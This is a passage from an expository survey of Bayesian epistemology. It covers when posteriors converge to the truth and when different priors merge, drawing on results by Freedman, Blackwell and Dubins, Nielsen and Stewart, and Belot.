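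The truth is in the support of Finn's prior, because hypotheses with high enough caps are as close to the truth as we like and have positive credence. But the machine will eventually print a number above any given cap, which refutes the hypothesis with that cap. Suppose the first 1,000 numbers average 2 and the largest is 10. These results are about 10¹²⁵ times as probable under cap 10 as under the false hypothesis. However, Finn's prior credence in all caps of 10 or more was less than one in 10^1,000,000, so he is now practically certain of the false hypothesis. Further numbers will only strengthen his conviction. In the long run, about half the numbers will be 1s, but his credence that the next number will be a 1 will tend to 3/4.

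Finn's credences are coherent and countably additive, and he gives every finite run of numbers positive credence. The problem, as Freedman explains, is that the evidence at any stage covers only finitely many results, while the agent must draw conclusions about all the possible ones. A strong prejudice about the rare results can then ruin opinions about the common ones.

In 1965 Freedman proved that failure is topologically typical in this setting. A set is *nowhere dense* if every open region contains a smaller open region that the set misses. A countable union of nowhere dense sets is *meagre*, and the complement of a meagre set is *residual*. Mathematicians think of meagre sets as small and residual sets as large. In Belot's summary, a residual set of priors have full support over the chance hypotheses but are consistent at only a meagre set of them. This shows that full support offers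 little protection when there are infinitely many possible results. It doesn't show that most people's priors will mislead them, since nobody picks a prior at random and a residual set can have probability 0.

Consistent priors do exist for these problems. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe a construction in which one breaks a stick of length 1 into pieces, one for each possible result. Each break removes a fraction of what remains of the stick, and the length of the piece removed is the chance of the corresponding result. The agent is uncertain about these fractions and treats them as independent of one another. Her prior is consistent at every chance hypothesis if each fraction could fall in any interval between 0 and 1 and the fractions' expected values add up to infinity.

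She can hold any opinions she likes about the chances of the first million results and break the stick only for the rest, so a consistent prior can approximate any prior as closely as we like. Finn could avoid his fate this way and keep his opinions about the numbers he is ever likely to see, but no coherence norm requires him to change his prior.

### Inconsistency in practice

Many Bayesians objected that nobody would ever use the priors in Freedman's examples. But in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed that a consistent stick-breaking prior can become inconsistent if we mix it with a lump of credence in a single hypothesis. Such mixtures resemble the priors that the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended for testing precise hypotheses.

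In 1986 Diaconis and Freedman found the same problem with a prior that a statistician had proposed for practical use. The prior was meant for estimating a quantity from repeated measurements when all we know about the errors is that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely. It combines a bell-shaped spread of credence over the quantity with a standard kind of prior over the possible patterns of error, centred on the Cauchy distribution, which allows for occasional very large errors. For some patterns of error, the resulting estimate keeps swinging between two wrong values, one on either side of the truth. In those cases, the average or the median of the measurements would have led to the right answer.

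This happens because in these cases the estimate behaves, in large samples, as if the errors followed the Cauchy distribution. Each measurement x then multiplies the support for a candidate value θ by a factor proportional to 1/[1 + (x − θ)²]. Suppose that the true value is 0 and that every error is either 2 or −2. One measurement of each kind contributes a factor of 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25 to the support for 0, but a factor of 1/16 to the support for both √3 (about 1.73) and −√3. After 50 such pairs, each of the wrong values has about five billion times as much support as the right one. Which wrong value has more support depends on whether there have been more errors of 2 or of −2 so far, so the estimate swings back and forth between them. The published counterexample uses a smoothed version of this error pattern, a curve with three peaks, the highest at 0.

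For some patterns of error, such as a curve that rises to a single peak and then falls, the estimate does converge to the truth. Critics objected that the three-peaked curve is not really in the support of the prior, which gives probability 1 to patterns of a different mathematical type. Diaconis and Freedman replied that the prior gives positive credence to every region around the curve, and that it gives credence 0 to *every* particular pattern. After the fact, one can always find some feature that sets a troublesome pattern apart.

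They accept that someone who really has a precise prior should use it and ignore failures that it gives probability 0. But hardly anyone has precise opinions about infinitely many unknown chances. People usually choose a prior that is mathematically convenient and expect the data to correct its details. Diaconis and Freedman warn that in problems of this size, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

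Their advice is to imagine various sets of data, work out the posterior for each, and revise the prior if any posterior seems unacceptable. This is sensible, and it would quickly reveal the problem with Finn's prior. But it relies on a judgement about which posteriors are acceptable, and Finn could find nothing wrong with his own and still be coherent.

### Hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart

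Some hypotheses cannot be settled by an agent's evidence, whatever her prior. In Belot's example, a coin is biased two to one towards either heads or tails, and it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. An agent who learns only the results of the tosses can find out which way the coin is biased but not what kind of coin it is. Suppose that, given a bias towards heads, her credences in "nickel", "dime" and "quarter" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the coin is biased towards heads, her credences will tend to these values, however many tosses she sees.

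The convergence theorem does not apply here, because even the complete stream doesn't settle the question. As Huttegger points out, the posteriors still converge with probability 1, but not necessarily to 0 or 1. Bayesians therefore do not expect to learn the truth about everything. The same limitation applies to any two scientific theories that agree on the chance of every possible observation. No amount of evidence will change an agent's relative confidence in them from what it was in her prior.

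### Convergence without countable additivity

De Finetti and Savage did not require countable additivity, so they could not rely on the convergence theorem to hold for every coherent agent. Philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Cory Juhl and Kevin Kelly, whom Khan and colleagues quote, called countable additivity "a powerful axiom for scientific realism" that deserves close scrutiny, because so much of the case for long-run convergence depends on it.

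Iris, who is merely finitely additive, shows what can go wrong. With credence 1/2, she agrees with Ben about the coin. Her other half goes to the hypothesis that it will land heads exactly once, at a toss that de Finetti's infinite lottery selects. Call the hypothesis that there will be exactly one head *Once*. Ben gives it credence 0, so all of Iris's credence in it comes from the lottery:

| What Iris has seen | Her credence in *Once* |
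|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Ten tails | 0.999 |
| Ten tails, then a head | 0 |
| Ten tails, a head, then a million tails | 0 |

As in Dubins's example of the number on the screen, her credence drops to 0 because the lottery gave toss 11 no chance of being selected. So if *Once* is true, the only head will make Iris permanently certain that *Once* is false. She can work this out in advance, and she has credence 1/2 that it will happen because she has credence 1/2 in *Once*. *Deceptive credences* (2021) calls conditional probabilities "deceptive" when they converge to certainty in a false hypothesis in this way.

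The proof of the theorem fails for Iris at its second step, where we added up her credences in runs of different lengths. Her credence that *Once* is false will exceed 0.9 when the first head appears. She is certain that a head will eventually appear, but her credences that the first one will come at toss 1, toss 2, toss 3 and so on are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2.

However, some convergence survives. According to *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Savage's 1954 convergence result covers finitely many statistical hypotheses and needs only finite additivity. Suppose a coin has a bias of either 0.4 or 0.6, and an agent gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. If she defers to chance, she has a credence of about 0.82 that after 100 tosses she will be more than 99 per cent confident of the correct bias. For 300 tosses the figure is 0.998. These calculations involve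 only finite runs of tosses, so they are the same whether or not her credences about the infinite future are countably additive.

Even Iris's posteriors in *Once* converge in a weaker sense, which considers one date at a time. Before the tossing starts, her credence that her posterior will be off by more than 0.1 after ten tosses is only 1/2048. However late a date we pick, she expects any mistake to come after it. Her posteriors converge *in probability*, which means that for any margin of error, her credence that she will be outside it at toss n tends to 0 as n grows. They do not converge almost surely, since she has credence 1/2 that they will end up permanently wrong.

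### Almost-sure and almost-uniform convergence

Almost-sure convergence doesn't guarantee convergence by any particular time, and without countable additivity this limitation is more serious than it seems. Suppose de Finetti's lottery selects the day a parcel will arrive. You are certain that it will arrive eventually, but for any day you name, you are certain that it will not have arrived by then. *Essays on Learning and Induction*, a thesis by Michael Nielsen, uses an example with this structure to distinguish almost-sure convergence from a stronger kind.

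Posteriors converge *almost uniformly* if, for any positive number ε, we can set aside a single event with probability below ε so that, for each margin of error, there is one date after which the posteriors on all the remaining streams stay within that margin. The agent can then name a date after which she is nearly certain to stay within the margin. For countably additive agents, the two kinds of convergence are equivalent. Ann can therefore name such a date for any hypothesis that the stream settles, though the date may be very far off and she could be wrong about it.

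In 2021 Nielsen published a theorem that a finitely additive agent converges almost uniformly if and only if she meets two conditions. First, she must be able to approximate every hypothesis, as closely as she likes, by one that finitely many observations decide. Second, for any hypothesis and any threshold, her credence that her posterior will *ever* exceed the threshold must equal the sum of her credences that it will first do so after one observation, after two, and so on. The first two steps of the proof above rely on these properties. Whether Iris meets the first condition depends on her lottery. If it gives the even-numbered tickets probability 1/2, she fails it, because no hypothesis that finitely many tosses decide comes close to "exactly one head, at an even-numbered toss". If it gives every set of tickets a probability of either 0 or 1, as some versions of de Finetti's lottery do,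 she meets it. She fails the second condition in both cases.

Khan and colleagues proved that both conditions are necessary but not jointly sufficient. Nielsen's proof sets aside a separate event for each margin of error, but almost-uniform convergence requires a single event that works for every margin. If the agent's probabilities are countably additive, we can combine the separate events into one that still has a small probability. If they are only finitely additive, infinitely many events with tiny probabilities can together have probability 1.

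Variations on Iris's prior show what is at stake. Suppose her lottery gives every set of tickets a probability of either 0 or 1, and she replaces Ben's view with another. On the new view, the first head comes at toss k with probability 1/2ᵏ. After that, with probability 1 − θₖ there are no more heads, and otherwise the coin behaves like a fair one. The lottery still gives each particular toss credence 0, so when the first head comes at toss k, her credence that there will be another is exactly θₖ. Everything now depends on how the numbers θₖ behave:

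- If θₖ is always 1/2, her posteriors converge almost surely. If *Once* is true, the only head lowers her credence in it to 1/2, but the tails that follow bring it back towards 1. However, this setback could come arbitrarily late, so her posteriors do not converge almost uniformly.
- If θₖ is 1/(k + 1), late setbacks are small. A first head at toss 99 leaves her with credence 0.99 in *Once*. Her posteriors then converge almost uniformly, although she is still merely finitely additive.
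- In the counterexample to Nielsen's theorem, θₖ takes each of the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on for infinitely many k. The lottery has to be chosen to match these values. For any fixed margin, it gives probability 1 to the tosses for which θₖ is within the margin, but there is no single set of tosses with probability 1 along which θₖ tends to 0. Both of Nielsen's conditions hold and her posteriors converge almost surely, but they do not converge almost uniformly.

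The case where θₖ is 1/(k + 1) shows that countable additivity is not necessary even for the stronger kind of convergence. Someone who follows de Finetti can therefore have a prior that converges to the truth about every hypothesis the stream settles. But finite additivity alone does not guarantee this, as Iris's original prior shows. Nobody has yet found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a prior to converge almost surely, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether Nielsen's two conditions are always sufficient.

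## When different priors lead to agreement

Unlike the convergence theorem, which concerns one agent at a time, merging concerns two agents with different priors who see the same observations. Subjective Bayesians hope merging can explain why science is objective. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1963 that the merging of divergent opinions is "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". Patrick Suppes thought that a well-designed experiment would make differences between priors insignificant. If they are right, scientists can reach agreement through shared evidence, without the shared prior that objective Bayesians want.

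No finite amount of shared evidence guarantees this, and evidence can even drive people further apart. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two polling experts with these credences about who will win an election:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Second expert | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

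Suppose candidates 1 and 2 belong to party A, and candidates 3 and 4 to party B. Two experts have credences of 5/12 and 7/12 that party A will win. They then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. When they conditionalize on this news, the first expert's credence falls to 1/3 and the second's rises to 2/3. Neither has made a mistake. Their credences move in opposite directions because the first expert thinks party A has chosen its weaker candidate and the second thinks it has chosen its stronger one. Defenders of merging therefore appeal to what happens in the long run, as evidence accumulates.

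### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known result about merging. They measured the distance between two agents by the largest difference between their credences in any proposition about the data stream. A distance of 0 means complete agreement, and a distance of 1 means that one agent is virtually certain of a proposition to which the other gives credence 0.

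Let P and Q be the agents' priors, both countably additive. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every proposition that has credence 0 under P also has credence 0 under Q. The theorem is that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then

Q(the distance between the two agents' posteriors tends to 0) = 1.

The direction of absolute continuity matters. When Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, any event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. The agent with prior Q is therefore certain that the other agent's forecasts of the whole future will approach their own. The agent with prior P need not expect the forecasts to converge unless P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

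QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a proof based on the ratio of the two agents' credences in the results so far. Call this ratio Zₙ:

Zₙ = Q(first n results) / P(first n results).

1. By P's lights, Zₙ is a martingale, and with probability 1 it settles down to some limit, Z. Absolute continuity ensures that one can recover Q from P by weighting each stream by its value of Z.
2. After n results, one can likewise recover Q's posteriors from P's by weighting each stream by Z/Zₙ. The distance between the posteriors is therefore half the average size of Z − Zₙ, by P's current credences, divided by Zₙ.
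3. This average tends to 0 as Zₙ settles down. By Q's lights Z is above 0 with probability 1, so dividing by Zₙ does no harm.

Ann and Cleo show that the theorem's guarantee can hold in one direction only. Cleo gives credence 0.9 to her special stream of a hundred heads and then endless tails, and she distributes the remaining 0.1 in proportion to Ann's credences. Anything to which Cleo gives credence 0 therefore also gets 0 from Ann. So Ann is certain that Cleo will come to agree with her, which will happen as soon as a toss departs from the special stream. But Cleo has no such assurance about Ann, because Ann gives that stream credence 0.

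Cleo's expectations follow from Nielsen and Stewart's "Consensus-or-Polarization Law". Any countably additive prior Q divides into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to P and a part concentrated on propositions to which P gives credence 0. If the first part has weight δ, and P gives positive credence to every finite run that Q does, then Q gives credence δ to merging and 1 − δ to the distance tending to 1, its maximum. For Cleo, δ is 0.1, so she has credence 0.9 that she and Ann will polarize in this way, and credence 0 in any outcome between agreement and polarization. Nielsen and Stewart note that this yields a converse to Blackwell and Dubins's theorem: under the same condition on finite runs, Q gives merging credence 1 only if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P.

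### Strong and weak merging

Ben is certain that the proportion of heads will tend to 1/2, and Ann gives that exact value credence 0. Their priors are *mutually singular*, meaning that each agent gives credence 1 to something the other gives credence 0, so neither prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. No finite run of tosses can change these credences, so the distance between Ann and Ben is 1 before the first toss and stays at 1 forever.

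Yet Ben is certain that Ann's forecast of the *next* toss will approach his, because her forecasts approach the observed proportion of heads, which he is certain will tend to 1/2. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) distinguished *weak* merging, in which the agents' credences about the next observation converge, from the *strong* merging that Blackwell and Dubins had studied, in which their credences about the whole future converge. According to Ben's credences, Ann merges with him weakly but not strongly.

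The difference shows up in forecasts of long runs of tosses. Suppose 5,000 of the first 10,000 tosses land heads. Ann and Ben then both have credence 1/2 in heads on the next toss. But Ben's credence that the proportion of heads in the next million tosses will be between 0.499 and 0.501 is about 0.95, while Ann's is only about 0.16. She still thinks the bias might be 0.495 or 0.505, and a million tosses would reveal such a bias.

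Whether weak merging occurs depends on whose probabilities we use to judge it, just as with strong merging. Ann is certain that the proportion of heads will tend to some value other than 1/2. She therefore expects her forecasts to approach that value while Ben's remain at 1/2, and she expects the final gap to be 1/4 on average.

*Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) uses a theorem from earlier work in probability theory that clarifies how the two kinds of merging are related. If both priors have full support, Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P exactly when, with probability 1 according to Q, the squared distances between the agents' next-toss forecasts have a finite sum. (The theorem uses the Hellinger distance, which is roughly proportional to the plain difference between forecasts when neither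 is close to 0 or 1.) Ben expects the squared difference between his forecast and Ann's to be about 1/(4n) after n tosses. This shrinks to 0, but 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/12 + … has no finite sum, so Ann's forecasts approach Ben's too slowly for strong merging.

QuantEcon compares two agents whose opinions merge strongly. A sceptic with the prior Beta(1, 8) begins with credence 1/9 in heads, and an optimist with the prior Beta(8, 1) begins with 8/9. After n tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by 7/(n + 9), and the squares of these differences have a finite sum. In a simulation with a coin of bias 0.65, the distance between their opinions about the whole future fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses, by which time their forecasts of the next toss were only 0.011 apart. QuantEcon approximates the distance as about 5.85/√n, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses. The agents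 can therefore agree closely about the next toss within a practical number of tosses, long before they agree about the whole future.

Economists are particularly interested in weak merging. Kalai and Lehrer used merging to argue that rational players of an endlessly repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* relaxed the requirement again, so that forecasts of the near future need only be close at almost all times. Many pairs of priors agree in this sense even without absolute continuity.

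Huttegger and colleagues also identify the data streams on which weak merging happens, for priors that have full support and that an algorithm could compute. Roughly, a stream is *Martin-Löf random* relative to Q if it passes every test for atypical streams that an algorithm could carry out, where Q determines what counts as atypical. A stream in which 60 per cent of the tosses land heads in the long run fails such a test relative to Ben's prior. Huttegger and colleagues prove that a stream is Martin-Löf random relative to Q exactly when Q merges weakly along it with every computable prior that is close enough to Q at the start. A prior P is close enough if the expected value of the logarithm of Zₙ under Q stays below some fixed limit as n grows. They measure merging by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose total over all the tosses must be finite.

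This replaces "almost surely" with a definite class of streams, so the guarantee no longer excludes an unspecified set of probability 0. However, the class still depends on Q, and nothing ensures that the actual stream belongs to it. Ann's prior is not close enough to Ben's for the result to apply, because the expected logarithm under Ben's prior grows without limit, though very slowly.

### How often priors merge

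In the working paper *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, Miller and Sanchirico (1997) prove that two priors drawn at random are almost surely mutually singular, and that each agent assigns probability zero to even weak merging. Absolute continuity therefore excludes almost all pairs of priors drawn this way, although economists have often presented it as a technical condition that excludes only a few perverse cases.

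Their notion of a random prior relies on the fact that a prior over data streams is equivalent to a list of forecasts, one for each finite run of results. To draw a prior at random is to draw all these forecasts at random. They need not be independent of one another, but along each stream they must satisfy at least one of two conditions:

- There are always later tosses at which no narrow range of forecasts contains a large share of the population.
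- Forecasts far apart in the stream are nearly independent of each other, and the variation between people does not shrink to nothing.

For example, suppose each person is certain that the tosses are independent with a particular fixed bias, and these biases are spread evenly over the population. The first condition holds, and two people drawn at random have probability 0 of sharing a bias. Or suppose that, for each person and each finite run of tosses, a separate fair coin flip determines whether the person's forecast is 1/3 or 2/3. The second condition holds, and any two people's forecasts keep differing by 1/3 about half the time, however many tosses they see.

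The proof uses the ratio Zₙ again. If it tended to a positive number, the two agents' next-toss forecasts along the stream would have to converge to each other, because the ratio changes whenever the forecasts differ. The conditions prevent this. P is certain that the ratio has a limit, and so is certain that the limit is 0. By the same argument, Q is certain that the inverse ratio tends to 0, so the two agents are certain of incompatible things.

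The conditions on the population come close to assuming the conclusion, however. If everyone has a Beta prior, their forecasts gather around the observed proportion as the tosses accumulate, so neither condition holds, and any two of these people merge strongly. Miller and Sanchirico acknowledge that some restriction is necessary, because people who all have the same prior obviously agree. Their theorem shows that absolute continuity is a substantial assumption about how alike people's priors are. It does not show that actual scientists rarely merge, since scientists' forecasts are not drawn at random. They conclude that theories of learning should make such assumptions openly and base them on evidence about how people think.

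Coherence gives people no reason to share their null sets, which are the propositions they give credence 0. The probability axioms constrain only how each person's own credences fit together. Countable additivity and full support don't help, because Ann and Ben satisfy both. Regularity would help, but no real-valued prior over all the data streams can be regular.

Nielsen and Stewart ask which prior other people's priors ought to be absolutely continuous with respect to. No prior meets this condition for everyone. Ann could accommodate Ben by giving credence 0.01 to his view and 0.99 to her own. His prior would then be absolutely continuous with respect to hers, and he would be certain of strong merging, but the merging would be slow. If exactly half the tosses landed heads, she would need about 15,400 tosses to reach credence 0.5 in his view and about 150 million to reach 0.99. She could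 also accommodate someone certain of a bias of 0.6 and someone certain of 0.7 in the same way. But there are uncountably many exact biases, and she can give positive credence to only countably many.

The condition also corresponds poorly to what we ordinarily call similar opinions. Two people with credences of 0.01 and 0.99 in a proposition can still have mutually absolutely continuous priors, but two people with credences of 0 and one in a million cannot. John Earman suggested that shared null sets might partly define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart object that scientists in a community would then satisfy the condition by definition, which is no evidence that actual research groups satisfy it. A subjective Bayesian can still explain agreement among people who already share a statistical model, which may cover much of ordinary science. But when people disagree about the model,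 the theorem may not apply, and calling one of them irrational would require a norm beyond coherence.

### Groups and uncertain evidence

Even if any two members of a group will merge, there may be no time by which all of them have merged. For example, a group might have one member for each prior of the form Beta(a, a), where a is a positive whole number. Any two members merge because their priors are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. But however many tosses they see, some member with a large enough a still gives heads a probability close to 1/2. If the proportion of heads settles at 0.8, the largest distance between members stays at its maximum of 1.

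Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1990 how to exclude such cases. Suppose that the priors in a group are all weighted averages of some finite number of priors, and that these all agree on which events have probability zero. Then the group merges *uniformly*, meaning that for any margin there is one date after which all the members are within that margin of one another. This is because conditionalizing turns an average of priors into an average of the corresponding posteriors, though the weights may change, so no two members are ever further apart than the two most distant of those posteriors. The result also applies to a person whose opinions are too vague for precise credences and are better represented by a set of priors, in which case evidence narrows the range of that person's opinions.

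Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, extend this result to Jeffrey conditionalization, the rule for updating on evidence that doesn't make anything certain. They build on Huttegger's *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (2015), which shows that whether opinions can merge depends on the kind of uncertain evidence people share.

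Suppose two gamblers have credences of 0.6 and 0.2 that a coin has landed heads, and both then glimpse it in poor light. If the glimpse brings both to the same new credence, such as 0.9, their evidence is uncertain but is called solid. Huttegger proved that opinions also merge on evidence of this kind, under some further conditions. As Stewart and Nielsen explain, one condition is that people do not expect their credences to rise or fall on average. Another ensures that propositions with very low credence at the start keep a low credence throughout. People may then settle on a shared credence such as 0.8 without becoming certain of anything.

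Alternatively, the glimpse might multiply each gambler's odds on heads by the same factor, as in a rule the philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 1978. With a factor of 6, the first gambler's odds go from 1.5 to 9, a credence of 0.9, while the second's go from 0.25 to 1.5, a credence of 0.6. After any number of further glimpses of the coin, the first gambler's odds will still be six times the second's. Their credences will come together only if the glimpses move both towards 0 or both towards 1. Huttegger found that merging does not generally hold for "fluid" evidence like this.

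For a subjective Bayesian, the positive result assumes a great deal. The theorem for solid evidence applies only once people agree on how far a glimpse should move their credences, and Jeffrey's rule leaves that open. Stewart and Nielsen also question how closely agreement depends on the updating rule. Someone whose credences after n observations are always within 1/n of those given by conditionalization will reach the same limits as someone who conditionalizes exactly.

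### Merging without countable additivity

Blackwell and Dubins assumed countable additivity, and their result can fail without it. Suppose Tess is certain that a coin will land tails on every toss. Theo has credence 1/2 that Tess is right and credence 1/2 that there will be exactly one head, at a toss selected by de Finetti's infinite lottery. The lottery gives each particular toss credence 0 of being selected, so Theo is as certain as Tess that any given toss will land tails. Tess's credence in any proposition is at most twice Theo's, so her prior is absolutely continuous with respect to his. But after any number of tails, Theo still has credence 1/2 that a head will eventually appear, while Tess has credence 0.

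Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that people can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, begin with compatible opinions in this sense, and still disagree forever. (Savage's axioms also require that one can divide the possibilities finely, which Tess and Theo could satisfy by watching a second coin that both consider fair.) Theo's prior is an average of two different opinions that agree about every finite run of tosses. No observation can favour one of these over the other, so he can never move towards either. Pomatto and colleagues prove that a prior merges with every opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to it exactly when the prior is not an average of this kind. All countably additive priors meet this condition, and so do some that are only finitely additive. Merging here means that, under the other agent's opinion, the distance between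 the two opinions tends to 0 in probability, which is weaker than almost sure convergence.

The same distinction determines whether a test can expose a fraudulent forecaster. Suppose a tester announces in advance which finite runs of results will count against each opinion that a self-proclaimed expert might state. The test is fair if an honest expert expects to pass it with high probability. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if experts may state any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, someone who knows nothing can pass any fair test with nearly the same probability, whatever the data, by choosing an opinion at random in a suitable way. If experts may state only opinions that merge with all compatible ones, there is a fair test that no such strategy is guaranteed to pass, because for each strategy some finite run of results would discredit every opinion it might select.

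## Whether certainty of eventual success is a defect

A countably additive agent is certain that her posteriors will converge to the truth about any hypothesis that the complete data stream settles. Glymour and Earman thought this certainty gives no one else a reason to trust her. Belot goes further and counts the certainty as a fault, using "orgulity", an old word for pride, in his title. He argues that Bayesians must be certain of success even at tasks where failure is, in a precise sense, the typical outcome.

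### Telling whether a sequence is periodic

A data stream is periodic if it repeats one finite block forever, such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails and so on. Suppose an agent watches a stream toss by toss and has to judge whether it is periodic. No finite run settles the question, because every run is the start of both periodic and non-periodic streams. Belot sets an easy standard for success. The agent's credence that the stream is periodic must eventually stay at 1/2 or above if it is periodic, and below 1/2 if it isn't.

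Ben, who is certain that the coin is fair, fails on every periodic stream. There are only countably many of them and he gives each credence 0, so even after a million repetitions of the same block he would still be certain that the stream is not periodic. Someone who is certain that the stream is periodic fails on every non-periodic stream.

Belot calls a prior *open-minded* about the question if, after any finite run, some further results would bring the credence in "periodic" to 1/2 or more and others would bring it below 1/2. Olga has such a prior. She gives half her credence to Ben's view and half to a list of all the periodic streams, of which the first gets nine tenths of that half, the second nine hundredths, and so on. "All heads" is first on the list. Here is how to build a stream that makes her change her mind forever:

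1. Show her ten heads. Ben's view gives this run a probability of 1/1024, while "all heads" makes it certain, so her credence in "periodic" rises above 0.998.
2. At each of the next five tosses, show the result that contradicts whichever periodic stream she now finds most probable. The first such result is a tail. Each one removes at least nine tenths of the weight on periodic streams but only half the weight on Ben's view, so the odds on "periodic" fall at least fivefold each time. They started at no more than 1,024 to 1, so her credence is now below 1/4.
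3. Treat the whole run so far as a block and keep repeating it. The stream that repeats this block forever is on her list, so it has some positive weight, which it keeps while Ben's view loses half its weight at every toss. Her credence in "periodic" eventually rises above 1/2 again.
4. Return to contradicting her favourite periodic stream for as long as it takes to bring her credence below 1/2, then repeat the new run, and so on without end.

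The same method works against any open-minded prior, since by definition there is always some continuation that would change the agent's mind.

Priors that are not open-minded also fail on some streams beginning with any given finite run. If further results could keep changing the agent's mind forever after that run, she fails on a stream that begins with it. Otherwise, some continuation brings her to a point after which no results could change her answer. Both periodic and non-periodic streams are still possible at that point, so her answer is wrong for some of them. Every prior's failure set is therefore *dense*, meaning that it contains streams beginning with every finite run.

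The failure set of an open-minded prior is also residual, or topologically large. This can be shown with a game in which two players build a data stream by taking turns adding a finite block of results, and the second player tries to keep the finished stream out of a given set. John Oxtoby proved in 1957 that the set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always works. Suppose the set contains the streams on which Olga succeeds. On every turn, the second player can add results that push her credence above 1/2 and then below it, so she never settles on an answer, whatever the first player does. Her successes therefore form a meagre set, which makes her failures residual. Yet she gives her failures credence 0, because her prior is countably additive.

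### Two kinds of largeness

Ben is certain that the proportion of heads will tend to 1/2, but the streams where this happens form a meagre set. Suppose the first 1,000 tosses include 500 heads. The second player can add 4,000 heads, which raises the proportion to 0.9, and then 40,000 tails, which lowers it to 0.1. By aiming closer to 1 and 0 on each turn, the player can make the proportion swing forever across almost the whole range, as it does in a topologically typical stream.

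The two kinds of largeness differ because a player in the game may choose any possible block of results, however improbable. A player could choose 4,000 heads in a row, though Ben's credence in that block is about 10⁻¹²⁰⁴. A residual set is one that a player can always steer the stream into, while a set with probability 1 is one the stream will almost surely end up in if nobody is steering and the probabilities are correct.

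In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando explains that this clash seems alarming because topological typicality does not depend on anyone's opinions, whereas it is the agent's own prior that assigns the failure set probability 0. But the clash alone is not a sign of a bad prior, since every countably additive prior over data streams assigns credence 0 to some residual set. Belot objects because such a set can contain the agent's own failures on a question she cares about.

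### Failure of calibration

The argument so far depends on open-minded priors, so a Bayesian might try to escape it by forbidding them. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, proves a related result for every prior. Suppose someone forecasts each day the probability of snow on the next. Call the forecaster *high-low calibrated* if the average difference between forecast and outcome tends to 0 both on the days when the forecast is at least 1/2 and on the days when it is below 1/2. (If there are only finitely many days of one kind, they don't count.)

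No forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. An adversary who controls the weather can make it snow exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. If Ann forecasts snow as she forecasts heads, with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h snowy days out of n, this happens:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
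| Snow | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Whenever Ann forecasts 0.5, it stays dry, and whenever she forecasts less, it snows. Her overall average looks excellent, but she is badly wrong about each kind of day.

On every turn of the game, the second player can act as this adversary until the average error on one kind of day exceeds 0.25. The sequences on which any given forecaster is calibrated are therefore meagre. But Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated. Belot concedes that this need not worry a practical statistician, since long-run calibration is remote from practical questions, but it matters to someone who claims that rationality requires us to have coherent credences and conditionalize.

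### What the argument assumes

Belot imagines choosing a prior for the periodicity problem. Every candidate fails on infinitely many data streams, and changing a prior so that it succeeds on some of them makes it fail on others. You might choose one while thinking that it could fail on the actual stream. This seems a sensible attitude, but no countably additive prior allows it, because anyone who holds such a prior must be certain that it will succeed. The complaint is about this certainty, which is all that sets Bayesians apart, since every rule for guessing from finite data has similar failures.

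They cannot express this doubt, because giving credence to a possible failure enables them to learn in that case. Suppose Ben begins to give one particular periodic stream credence 0.001. If the stream appears, he will come to recognize it, because his credence in its rivals will shrink toward 0 as the tosses continue. He still gives credence 0 to the remaining cases in which he would fail to learn.

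Several critics took Belot to mean that agents *must* doubt their eventual success when failure is typical. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that the argument needs only the weaker claim that they *may*. They compare it with de Finetti's infinite lottery. De Finetti did not say that everyone must consider the lottery fair, only that a rational person could. On this reading, three claims conflict:

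1. Rational priors must be countably additive.
2. Rational agents conditionalize a single prior.
3. It is sometimes rational to have positive credence that one's posteriors will fail to converge to the truth about a question the data stream settles, at least when such failure is topologically typical.

The convergence theorem shows that the first two claims together rule out the third, so everyone has to give up one of them. Belot keeps the third and rejects Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Brian Weatherson argued in 2015 that modesty requires imprecise credences, which means giving up the single prior. If a set of priors represents an agent's opinion, each countably additive prior in the set still assigns probability 1 to its own success, but one prior can assign positive probability to the streams on which another fails.

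### Rejecting the topological standard

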